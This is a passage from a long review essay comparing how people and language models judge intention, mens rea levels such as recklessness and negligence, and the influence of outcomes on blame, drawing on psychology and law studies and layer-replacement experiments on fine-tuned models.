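The pretrained models rated harmful and helpful side effects as almost equally intentional, while every fine-tuned model rated harmful ones as clearly more intentional. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes this difference. They also say that models often amplify human biases, which fits the two larger Gemma models but not the others. The difference in the Llama and Mistral models' ratings was only about half that in people's ratings, partly because these models rated helpful side effects as more intentional than people did.

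### Replacing one layer

Raimondi and colleagues then looked for the effect inside the three middle-sized models. Models of this size process text through a few dozen layers. They represent each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer adjusts. In the fine-tuned models, the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differed most in the middle and later layers, while in the pretrained models they differed very little in any layer.

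To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers ran the same scenario through both versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the pretrained model's. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then produced a rating. They repeated this for each layer. At the most effective layer, the difference between the harm and help ratings fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma.

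The method is less targeted than Raimondi and colleagues suggest when they call it surgical, because the activations at a given layer depend on all the layers below it. Replacing them at layer 15, say, also removes the effects of fine-tuning on layers 1 to 14. The result is roughly a pretrained model for the first half of the calculation and a fine-tuned one for the second half. Since the pretrained model barely shows the effect, it isn't very surprising that this hybrid can lose it. The figures are also the lowest of several dozen results, one for each layer, so they make the method look more effective than a typical replacement would.

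We also can't infer the ratings themselves from a difference of zero. The hybrid might have judged harm and help by the same sensible standard, or it might have lost the ability to rate meaningfully and given similar numbers to everything. Raimondi and colleagues checked for general damage by replacing activations at a central layer and running four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points compared with the fine-tuned models, although Mistral's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 56% to 46%. These results suggest that the hybrids' knowledge was largely intact. But the pretrained models scored nearly as well as the hybrids, so a good score doesn't show that a model can still use a rating scale.

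### Does fine-tuning teach the bias?

The same worry applies to the pretrained models. A pretrained model may not treat "answer the question with a number from 0 to 10" as an instruction. Suppose such a model had learned the human asymmetry perfectly but produced an irrelevant number nine times out of ten. Its difference between harm and help would shrink from 3.15 to about 0.3, which is in the range the pretrained models showed. Fine-tuning would then reveal the effect by teaching the model to answer the question, without teaching it anything new about intention.

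Some details of the results fit this alternative. Several of the pretrained averages are near the middle of the scale, where random numbers would put them. The two smallest pretrained models showed no effect, while the four larger ones all leaned slightly in the human direction, as one would expect if larger models understood the question a bit more often. The activations are inconclusive because the researchers measured them at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its number. While reading the story, a pretrained model could register that Bill's gadget kills babies and still have no rating ready by the end of the prompt. Raimondi and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries already latent in the pretrained model.

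However, learning to answer questions can't easily explain everything in the table. The largest Gemma model ended up with a difference of 6.07, almost twice the human one. Among fine-tuned models of similar size, the effect was more than twice as large in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning, or its interaction with what each model had learned before, therefore seems to affect how strong the asymmetry is. It is still unclear whether the asymmetry exists before fine-tuning.

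As a control, researchers could ask the pretrained models to rate a planned stabbing and an accidental sneeze on the same scale. If a model rated both near 5, its flat ratings of Bill would be uninformative. Researchers could also skip the ratings and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Bill killed them intentionally" and "Bill killed them unintentionally" as continuations of the story. If a pretrained model passed the control and still treated harm and help alike, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning produces the effect.

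### Harm as a means

The damage to the environment is a side effect because the chairman's plan would work just as well without it. If his company instead poisoned a river to win the contract for cleaning it up, the harm would be a means, a step the plan needs. Many philosophers think causing harm as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. This is one reason to accept pulling the lever in the trolley problem but object to pushing a man off the footbridge.

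Fränken and colleagues used this distinction to build the dilemmas for their comparison of people and models. Each scenario has eight versions, which differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to stop someone else from causing it. GPT-4 filled in templates for 50 scenarios, which gave 400 items. The researchers tested ten of the scenarios, using only mild harms because severe ones can overwhelm the effects of the other factors. A hundred participants rated whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table shows the estimated changes in their ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

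| Change to the story | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Harm is avoidable, not inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

People noticed the distinction between means and side effect, but it mattered less than whether the harm was avoidable. Nie and colleagues had found no clear effect of the distinction in *MoCa*. The effect may be weak because the stories don't separate the two clearly. In one "means" version, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which requires closing it to residents for a while. The residents' disappointment doesn't improve the park in the way that the man's body stops the trolley, so it looks more like a side effect labelled as a means. GPT-4 had trouble telling the two apart when it wrote both kinds of story together, so the researchers had it write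 them separately, but this may not have fully solved the problem.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 shared both tendencies, but their ratings of intention were less informative than their ratings of permissibility. For intention, the models often chose either the lowest rating or the neutral answer, which Fränken and colleagues treat as a refusal. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 for permissibility but only 0.30 for intention.

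Those low ratings seem to conflict with the chairman story, where GPT-4 called a foreseen side effect intentional every time. The wording may explain part of the difference. Someone can say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but deny that he *intended* to harm it, because "intended" suggests that the harm was part of his aim. Criminal law makes a related distinction between purpose and knowledge. Researchers who compare models on "intention" across studies need to check whether the question used "intentionally" or "intended". It may also matter that Noor never says she doesn't care about the residents, and that a closed park is a much smaller harm.

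More recent evidence on means and side effects comes mostly from the explanations models write. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five recent models with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 judged it permissible to pull the trolley lever and classed its own reasoning as utilitarian, but added that pulling the lever uses the worker as a means less directly than some other versions of the problem do, which would be irrelevant to a strict utilitarian. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same verdict and mentioned only the number of lives. GPT-5.5 can evidently draw the distinction, but a single verdict can't show that the distinction affects its judgments. To test that, researchers would have to compare its ratings of two stories that differ only in whether the plan needs the harm. The lever and footbridge cases don't meet that condition, because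 the footbridge case also involves a push.

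## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Knobe's participants could say only that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally or that he had not. Criminal courts need finer distinctions, because the same death can be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on what the person who caused it was thinking. The best-known American scheme is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for criminal statutes. It ranks guilty states of mind (*mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind"), from most to least serious, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014), 34 US states have adopted the template or borrowed heavily from it.

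### One spill, five states of mind

Suppose Martin, who runs a metal workshop, empties a drum of used acid into the drain behind it. The acid runs into a ditch on the next property and burns his neighbour's feet. His act and her burns are the same in every version below.

| Level | What Martin is thinking | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He sees her standing in the ditch and pours the acid to hurt her | Causing the injury is his "conscious object" |
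| Knowledge | He sees her there and only wants an empty drum, but has no doubt that the acid will reach her | He is aware that the injury is practically certain |
| Recklessness | He can't see the ditch but knows that she often works there in the mornings, and he takes the chance | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Negligence | He never wonders where the drain leads, although a sign beside it says so | He should be aware of such a risk but isn't |
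| Blameless | An inspector who misread the plans has assured him that the drain leads to a sealed tank | None of the above |

The versions in the table first remove Martin's aim of hurting her, then his certainty that he will, and then any awareness that he might. In the last version, he also has a good excuse for being unaware.

Recklessness and negligence also require that ignoring or missing the risk be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in Martin's situation. A surgeon who knows an operation will probably kill the patient isn't reckless if the patient has no safer option. A more serious state of mind also satisfies any lower requirement, so Martin can't escape a charge of reckless injury by proving he caused the injury on purpose.

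In this scheme, the chairman acted knowingly but not purposely. The *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so under the Code he did not harm the environment intentionally. Most people in Knobe's study said he did. A language model that answers "no" to Knobe's question may therefore be using the word in this legal sense, and researchers can't tell whether the answer is wrong until they specify which meaning they want.

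### Where people confuse the levels

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people draw these distinctions. They wrote 30 stories about a man called John, with harms ranging from trivial damage to death. Each story had five versions, one for each level and one blameless, which differed only in the second of three sentences. Participants read one version of each story. In earlier research by Paul Robinson and John Darley, people had assigned more liability for knowing acts than for reckless ones, but they had read all the versions of a story, which makes the differences between them easy to notice.

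Nine criminal law professors sorted the 150 texts into the right categories 84% of the time. A group of 201 lay participants with the legal definitions in front of them did much worse. The table shows their accuracy next to average punishment ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. Ginther and colleagues collected the ratings later from 94 other people, using slightly reworded definitions.

| Level | Sorted correctly | Punishment |
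|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 1.4 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so participants had some grasp of every category. They also generally punished in the order the law expects, except that they hardly distinguished knowledge from recklessness. In Shen and colleagues' first experiment, where 196 people punished John without seeing any definitions, their ratings for the two differed reliably in only six of the 30 stories. In one of those six, people punished John more when he was reckless than when he acted knowingly. Giving participants the definitions didn't help, and ratings of blame followed the same pattern as ratings of punishment.

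Homicide is one of the few crimes that depend on the distinction between knowledge and recklessness. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years, which a judge could replace with probation.

People might punish knowing and reckless acts alike because they can't tell them apart, or because they can but don't think the difference matters. Ginther and colleagues tried to find out which by making recklessness easier to recognise. In the original stories, for example, John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur, which sounds close to knowledge. When they changed this to "realizes there is some risk", the share of participants who correctly identified recklessness rose from 42% to 70%. With all the new phrases together, accuracy reached 59%. In about 70% of the remaining errors, participants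 classed reckless acts as knowing ones.

The gap in punishment did not grow, even though some of the new phrases described a smaller risk. Better wording also can't explain why, in an earlier result, participants who sorted at least 75% of stories correctly still didn't punish the two levels significantly differently. These results are fairly good evidence that many people see the difference but give it little weight. The evidence would be stronger if participants had both sorted and punished the same stories, but none did.

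Shen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. An almost certain risk differs from a substantial one only in degree, and the law doesn't say exactly where one becomes the other. Wanting to cause harm and not wanting to differ in kind, as do noticing a risk and missing it. They also worried that the reckless John might have seemed worse because the stories said he "chooses to ignore" the danger, while the knowing John merely knew about it. Ginther and colleagues removed such phrases, and the punishment ratings for knowing and reckless harm still didn't differ.

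People can also call harm intentional when the person who caused it thought it was unlikely. In a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, an employer thought there was a 3% chance that a repair job would injure a worker. When the worker was electrocuted, 35% of participants said the employer had acted intentionally. The side-effect effect therefore doesn't seem to require the near-certainty that the chairman had.

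Lay judgment looks better in a different kind of test. In *Modeling guilty minds*, a preprint, 212 people read about someone carrying contraband and inferred his state of mind from six details, including what the contraband was and whether anyone had offered to pay him. Its subtitle reports that laypeople "treat knowledge as categorically distinct from recklessness". This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, which came from stories about whether John foresaw a result. The smuggling story is about whether someone knew an existing fact, what was in the bag. Most people can probably distinguish knowing what is in a bag from suspecting it more easily than "almost certain to happen" from "likely to happen".

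### Inferring what someone believed and wanted

Sentences such as "John is practically certain that it will hit the window" describe a person's state of mind directly, so readers have little to infer. But jurors have to infer what a defendant was thinking from what he did and said. A language model has to do the same when it reads a police report or a user's account of an accident.

Formal definitions make it easier to see what the model has to infer. Let $p$ be Martin's estimate of the chance of injury, and $r$ the estimate a reasonable person in his position would make. If he isn't trying to hurt his neighbour, he acts knowingly when $p$ is close to 1. He is reckless when $p$ is lower but still substantial and he has no good reason to take the risk. If the danger never occurs to him, he is negligent when $r$ is substantial and blameless when $r$ is close to 0. Purpose depends on what he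 was trying to do, which can't be inferred from $p$ alone.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) proposes legal tests for whether an algorithm intended harm, but the cases it collects are just as useful for working out what a person intended. In one, an assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, he intended the death, however unlikely he was to hit. A model that measured intent by the likelihood of harm would get this case wrong.

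A person can also intend a result they don't welcome. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was a necessary step in his plan. To apply this reasoning, a model has to determine what the agent's plan was and whether it would still have worked without the harm, not just whether the agent was pleased about the harm.

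Side effects bring a different complication. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on its cargo, knowing that the passengers will die if it explodes. If the bomb works only half the time, $p$ is about 0.5, which suggests recklessness. But the deaths are practically certain if his plan succeeds. A definition that the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed in 1993 deals with this by asking what he knew would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose". In symbols, the relevant quantity is

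$$P(\text{deaths}\mid\text{the plan succeeds})$$

and not the overall probability of deaths. The *Model Penal Code* instead asks whether he was aware that his conduct was practically certain to cause the result. Read literally, that could put the same bomber one level lower, although a separate rule for extreme recklessness might still make the killing murder. A model could therefore reason correctly about his beliefs and still give the wrong label for the country in question.

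Being almost certain that an act will cause harm isn't always enough for guilt, either. Ashton discusses a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will cause serious injury but the fire would otherwise kill the child. The father's belief about the injury looks like Martin's in the version where he knows the acid will reach his neighbour. To separate the cases, a model has to account for what the father was trying to prevent.

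Inferring $p$ from $r$ is also difficult. The more obvious a danger is, the harder it is to believe someone who denies having seen it, so what a reasonable person would have foreseen is evidence of what Martin foresaw. But a model that assumed he saw what anyone would see would treat every negligent act as reckless. English judges made a similar assumption in a 1961 decision, which held that a person intended the natural consequences of an act, as a reasonable person would foresee them. The law soon abandoned this test, which had blurred the distinction between murder and manslaughter.

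For companies, records could replace some of this guesswork. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes that a company is reckless if it runs an information system despite a validation certificate showing that the system is dangerously unreliable. A certificate is easier to check than a state of mind. But if nobody at the company read it, the failure looks more like negligence, so the certificate can't establish recklessness unless the law treats a company as aware of whatever is in its files.

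### What would a reasonable person have noticed?

A judgment of negligence depends on $r$, which is not a fact about Martin's mind. What Martin could have known is a separate question of capacity. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) points out that the reasonable person is not the average person. An average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable one would not.

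Language models might have particular trouble with this distinction, because pretraining teaches them what people commonly write, which is partly a record of what people commonly do. In *MoCa*, text-davinci-003 leaned towards statistical norms when judging causes, which is only a hint that a model might excuse carelessness when everyone is careless. Researchers could test this directly by adding to the negligent version of Martin's story that most workshop owners in town never check their drains. A small drop in the negligence rating would be defensible, since common practice is some evidence of what an owner can be expected to know. A rating near zero would suggest that the model had confused the reasonable person with the typical one.

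The standard also doesn't change to fit a person's own poor judgment. Rane describes *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, in which a man built a haystack near the edge of his land. When his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, the man said he would chance it. The case is a classic example of negligence in civil law, where one person sues another for compensation. But he would probably count as reckless under modern criminal definitions, because he knew about the danger and went ahead.

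"Negligent" has at least two meanings in the legal writing that models learn from. In a civil case, it can mean any failure to take reasonable care. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care and excludes people who consciously ran the risk. If a model labels Menlove negligent, the label is correct in the civil sense. An experiment on the criminal meaning needs to include that definition in the prompt.

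Other legal systems place the boundaries differently, so no single ranking can be the correct answer for every country. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), some have a separate category of conscious negligence, in which a person foresees a possible harm but believes it won't happen. Martin might fall into this category if he knew his neighbour often worked in the ditch but felt sure she was away that morning. English and American law are divided on whether ordinary, unconscious negligence counts as a guilty state of mind.

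### What experiments on models have covered

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how people and language models judge the same harm at all four levels, although studies of particular legal systems, or of models acting as jurors or sentencers, may have made part of that comparison. The better-known experiments on models each cover one part of the scale.

Researchers have studied the boundary between purpose and knowledge most, although they didn't describe it in those terms. The law treats a necessary step in a plan as intended, so the comparison of means and side effects by Fränken and colleagues is roughly a comparison of purpose with knowledge. On that reading, both people and models rated intention higher for purpose than for knowledge, which is consistent with the law.

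The chairman story used by Almeida and colleagues tests only knowledge. It has no version in which the chairman merely suspects that the program might cause damage, or in which he has never read the report. We therefore can't tell whether the models that called the harm intentional would have said the same of a reckless or careless chairman, as some of Mueller's participants did of the employer. Almeida and colleagues also collected ratings of recklessness and negligence, but in experiments that varied the outcome instead of what the agent was thinking.

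The human results suggest measuring separately whether a model names the right level and whether it gives that level weight. Models could well be much better than lay people at naming the level. Their training data includes a great deal of law, and phrases such as "practically certain" come directly from the statute, so they might sort John's stories just by matching words. Shen and colleagues saw the same risk with people and rotated five phrases for each level to reduce it. Their full set of stories has also been in print since 2011, so models may have been trained on the texts along with the right answers.

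A model could correctly label Martin reckless and still blame him only as much as if he had been careless, so accurate labels wouldn't show how it assigns blame. Similarly, in *MoCa*, text-davinci-002 noticed the relevant factors but didn't reach human-like verdicts. If a model simulating a judge chose a severe sentence without saying which state of mind it had found, we couldn't tell whether it had picked the wrong label or taken a harsh view of the right one.

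### An experiment across all four levels

A better experiment would use several dozen new stories like Martin's, each in five versions with the same act and injury. Researchers would give people and models only one version of a story at a time. For models, each version would need a separate conversation, because showing all five together could easily reveal what the researchers were varying.

Half the stories should state what the agent was thinking, and the other half should supply only evidence, such as where he was standing and what he had been told. A model that did well on the first half and badly on the second could apply the categories but would have trouble inferring what the agent believed and wanted. Researchers could check this by also asking the model how likely the agent thought the injury was and whether he was trying to cause it. The answers would show whether a wrong label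 came from misreading the agent or from misapplying the definition.

One set of prompts should ask the model to name the level, and another should ask for blame and punishment without mentioning the levels, because a model that names a category first might adjust its rating to fit. The researchers should then report the sorting errors and the gap in raw points between each pair of neighbouring levels, because an overall correlation would hide differences in those gaps. For example, if a model gave the five versions punishments of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, its ratings would correlate at 0.94 with the average human ratings in the table above, even though it would separate knowledge from recklessness by 2 points where people separate them by 0.1.

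Those 2 points would be an error in a model that stands in for human participants, but could be correct in a tool that helps lawyers apply Colorado's homicide statute. The experiment should therefore collect ratings both with and without instructions to follow the law. A model that distinguished the two tasks would widen the gap when told to apply the statute and narrow it when asked what most people would think.

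## The influence of outcomes on blame

In every version of the acid story, the neighbour suffers the same burns and only Martin's state of mind changes. Researchers can instead keep the state of mind fixed and change the outcome. Suppose Sally and John get equally drunk at a bar and drive home separately. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John arrives home without incident. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses this example to explain the puzzle of moral luck. Philosophers often assume that people blame Sally more than John. But people also tend to accept that we are responsible only for what we can control, and Sally couldn't control whether a child was in the road.

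### How a bad outcome could raise blame

One possibility is that people base blame partly on the outcome itself. Someone could agree that Sally and John took the same risk and were equally careless, and still blame Sally more because a child died. The causal process in Cushman's two-process account works roughly this way.

A bad outcome could also change how people see the risk. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable because one knows it happened. An onlooker who knows about the child may think an accident was likely all along, conclude that Sally should have expected one, and blame her for ignoring the danger. Someone who hears only about John knows of no accident that could bias their judgment in this way.

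Nobes and colleagues put more emphasis on carelessness. Stories about accidents rarely mention how careful the person was, so readers have to guess. On this account, they tend to assume the person was careless, and more careless if the outcome was worse. They might picture Sally swerving or looking at her phone. This needn't be a bias, since careless drivers have more accidents, so an accident is some evidence of carelessness.

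If hindsight or assumed carelessness explains the difference in blame, people who consider Sally and John equally negligent should blame them equally. If outcomes affect blame directly, those people should still blame Sally more.

### Judging one person or comparing two

Kneer and Machery tested this with stories about two mothers. Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but finds her son standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

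The table gives the standardised effect of the drowning, measured relative to the spread of the ratings. The last column gives the share of people who rated the mothers identically after reading about both.

| Question | Read about one mother | Read about both | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy was she? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Was it permissible? | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
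| How much punishment? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who think that a death should add to a mother's blame have no reason to change their minds when they see the two stories together. But if the death raises blame only by making the risk look greater, seeing both stories should remove the difference, because both mothers plainly took the same risk. It did for most people, and the remaining difference in average blame came from the 13% who rated the mothers differently. Many more people gave the mothers different punishments, so outcomes seem to matter in themselves to a good number of people when they decide how much to punish.

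These results partly conflict with Cushman's, in which outcomes affected blame almost as much as they affected punishment and hardly affected wrongness. In Kneer and Machery's results, the effect on blame was similar to the effect on wrongness. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was.

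Participants who read both stories can also easily tell what the researchers are studying, and some may have given equal ratings just to look consistent. However, when Kneer and Machery described in general terms two people whose identical acts turned out differently by chance, 83% agreed that both were equally blameworthy, but only 64% agreed that both deserved equal punishment.

### Hindsight bias or a reasonable inference?

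Kneer and Skoczeń looked more closely at how outcomes affect judgments of risk in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023). In their main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year, so she spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

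Each of 169 people read one version, then rated how likely a flood had been, whether Ms Russel had good reasons not to expect one, how reckless and negligent she was, and how much blame and punishment she deserved. All of these judgments were harsher in the version with the flood. When the researchers controlled for people's views of her reasons and her negligence, the outcome had no detectable further effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

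Kneer and Machery had found something similar with the mothers. People put the chance of an accident at 59% on average if the boy drowned and 47% if he didn't. They thought that Anna should have been more aware of the danger than Beth, but not that she had known more. This counts against the idea that people project their own knowledge of the outcome onto the person they are judging.

People may still call someone negligent to justify blame they have already assigned, as Alicke suggests, but two studies together give a slight reason to doubt this. Kneer and Machery asked for moral judgments before asking about negligence, Kneer and Skoczeń asked for them afterwards, and the pattern was much the same.

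Whether people are making a mistake is a harder question. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that they are, because the effect of the outcome on judgments of risk and negligence nearly vanishes when people compare two farmers. But a reasonable inference could vanish in the same way. Suppose an onlooker thinks the yearly risk of a flood is either 1% or 10%, and considers these equally likely. Before the season, the average estimate is 5.5%. By Bayes' theorem, a flood should make the onlooker more confident that the true risk is 10%:

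$$P(\text{risk is 10\%}\mid\text{flood})=\frac{0.5\times0.10}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.91$$

The estimated risk therefore rises to about 9.2% after a flood and falls to about 5.3% after a dry season. If the onlooker instead learns that one of two identical farms flooded and the other did not, the estimate is 9.1% for both farms. The onlooker reasons correctly in both cases.

This kind of inference can justify changing the estimated risk, but not calling Ms Russel more negligent. As Kneer and Machery point out, negligence depends on how the risk looked when the person acted, and Ms Russel didn't have the evidence that the flood later provided. In the story, nobody saw the downpour coming, so it is also strange to think she had more reason to expect it. Judgments of negligence are therefore probably biased, even if the change in estimated risk is partly reasonable.

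### Reducing the effect in people

Kneer and Skoczeń tried several ways to make people less sensitive to the outcome. The table gives the standardised effect of the flood on blame and punishment in each experiment.

| What participants did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before reading one ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings and learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
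| Read one ending and an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared two farmers, one for each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk in advance made little difference. The reductions in the second row are small enough to be due to chance, and in a repeat using a story about a driver speeding through an intersection, the effect on blame was slightly larger with the estimate than without it. Considering the other ending worked better. In the experiment that tested this, the effects were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment without the extra ending, and both fell by roughly half or more with it.

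The expert's testimony is the most informative case because it directly changed people's view of the risk. The expert said there had been a 5% chance of a flood. People who read this judged the risk and Ms Russel's negligence about the same whether or not the flood happened, as expected if hindsight had been distorting those judgments. They still blamed her somewhat more after a flood, so the outcome may also have a small direct effect on blame, at least when people see only one ending. More than half of the participants gave a probability above the 5% they had just read.

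### Carelessness and bad luck together

Ms Russel's story leaves some doubt about how careless she was. *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2022) varied both carelessness and the outcome. In its story, Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile contains either sticks or two hidden children, whom she kills. Some versions describe her as blameless, negligent or reckless, and others don't mention how careful she was.

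On a scale from 0 to 10, the children's deaths raised blame by only 0.94 points on average. Almost all of this increase came through participants' views of Cynthia's negligence and causal role, and the direct effect was 0.13. The deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points, of which 4.54 were a direct effect. Most participants would have jailed Cynthia only when she was negligent or reckless and killed the children. In that case, 80% would have jailed her for at least a few weeks, compared with 34% when she killed them without being negligent and 5% when she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks.

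When participants weren't told how careful Cynthia had been, they blamed her about as much as participants who were told she was negligent did. This supports the idea that readers assume carelessness when a story omits this information. It is also another reason to be wary of older experiments that changed only the outcome, because participants who seemed to be responding to bad luck may have been responding partly to carelessness they had assumed.

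The later study by Nobes and colleagues complicates this a little. In it, a householder hears noises upstairs and kills a man with either a gun or a baseball bat. The man turns out to be either a burglar or the boyfriend of the householder's daughter, who is fetching her things. When the householder used the bat, people blamed him more for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar. When he used the gun, which people considered more negligent, the victim's identity made no detectable difference to blame. An earlier experiment by Enzle and Hawkins found a difference only for the gun. The two cases also differ in more than luck, because some people may feel that a burglar brought the danger on himself.

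### Four models and the flooded farm

Almeida and colleagues gave the flood story to their four models from 2023, running each model 100 times in each of two experiments. In one experiment, the model estimated the risk, was shown a single ending, and then made the same six judgments as the human participants. In the other, the model was shown both farmers' stories and rated the two farmers together.

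When each run included only one ending, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave harsher ratings on all six questions if that ending was the flood. Across the models, the effects that were distinguishable from zero ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest effect in the matching human experiment was 0.83.

| Judgment | People, one ending | People, both endings | Claude 2.1, one ending | Claude 2.1, both endings |
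|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect a flood | 0.49 | At most 0.26 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | At most 0.26 | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 0.26 | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 0.49 | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Part of the contrast probably comes from the models' more uniform answers, which inflate standardised effects. In people, the effect of 0.56 on blame corresponds to about one point on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If Claude 2.1 had also raised its ratings by one point, but with a standard deviation of only 0.22, its standardised effect would be about 4.5. We therefore can't tell from 4.47 alone whether the flood changed Claude 2.1's blame ratings by more points than people's. But Almeida and colleagues found that raw ratings also changed by different amounts in people and models, so the smaller spread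 is probably not the whole explanation.

Claude 2.1's ratings of risk and negligence became less sensitive to the flood when it saw both endings, as people's did. The flood's effect on its blame ratings grew, although it shrank in people. The effect may have grown because the two farmers' ratings moved further apart or because the answers became more uniform, but either way Claude 2.1 did not treat the farmers as equally blameworthy. Llama 2 differed more from people, with larger effects on every judgment except the farmer's reasons for expecting a flood.

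GPT-4's answers to both endings are easier to interpret. It gave the two farmers similar ratings for probability, reasons, recklessness and negligence, but assigned the unlucky one more blame and punishment. The difference was so consistent that nearly every reply must have blamed her more, whereas most people blamed the two farmers equally. Because the other ratings were similar, hindsight and assumed carelessness cannot easily explain the extra blame. GPT-4 behaved more as if the deaths mattered in themselves. It put the chance of a flood at exactly 50% for both farmers in every valid reply, so it does not simply give different numbers to different people. The uniform 50% may be a way of avoiding an estimate, like the middle rating it gave when judging causes.

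GPT-4's average ratings in this experiment correlated with people's at 0.96, and all four models had their highest correlations here. This is probably largely because the questions used different scales. People's answers had an average standard deviation of about 10, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, so the calculation must have included probabilities on their original scale from 0 to 100. Any model that gives probabilities in the tens and other ratings in single digits will then correlate highly with people, even if its blame ratings differ from theirs.

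Many answers were also missing. Out of 100 runs, these were usable:

| Model | One ending | Both endings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 99 |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 | 86 |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 90 |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | 27 |

Some models gave too few numbers, too many or none. Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered questions on the seven-point scale with numbers from 10 to 70, which Almeida and colleagues converted back. The outcome had no detectable effect on Gemini Pro's blame ratings in either experiment, but with so few usable answers this is poor evidence that there was no effect. Llama 2's estimates of the risk differed between the two groups of runs before either group had received an ending, so the ending can't have caused that difference. It was much smaller than most of the later ones.

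### Keeping the ending from the model

Models in the one-ending experiment estimated the risk before they learned what happened, but the outcome still had large effects on their judgments. The experiment had no version without the estimates, so we can't tell whether they helped. The methods that worked better in people, describing the other ending or stating an expert's estimate, would be easy to add to a prompt.

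A language model can also judge negligence without knowing the outcome, which jurors can rarely do because they usually know that someone was hurt. A lawyer could give the model only the facts that Ms Russel had before the season began, ask how negligent she was, and keep that rating. The lawyer could then ask about punishment, where many people think outcomes should count, in a separate conversation that included the flood. The lawyer would have to choose the facts carefully, because a flood sometimes reveals things that were true beforehand, such as a crack in a barrier that the farmer should have inspected.

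### Crossing belief with outcome

Ms Russel never expects a flood, so her story tests only how people and models judge accidents. Psychologists more often vary both what the agent believes and what happens, as Cushman did with Jenny's welding. For example, a cook might believe that the mushrooms she serves are safe, or believe that they are poisonous, and her guest might die or be fine.

| | Guest is fine | Guest dies |
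|---|---|---|
| Cook believes they are safe | Ordinary dinner | Accidental harm |
| Cook believes they are poisonous | Attempted harm | Intended harm |

Accidental and attempted harms are the most informative comparison, because belief and outcome support opposite judgments. Someone who judged only by belief would blame the cook whose poisoning failed and excuse the one whose guest died by accident, while someone who judged only by outcome would do the reverse. The full design also shows whether a death adds as much blame when the cook meant no harm as when she was trying to kill.

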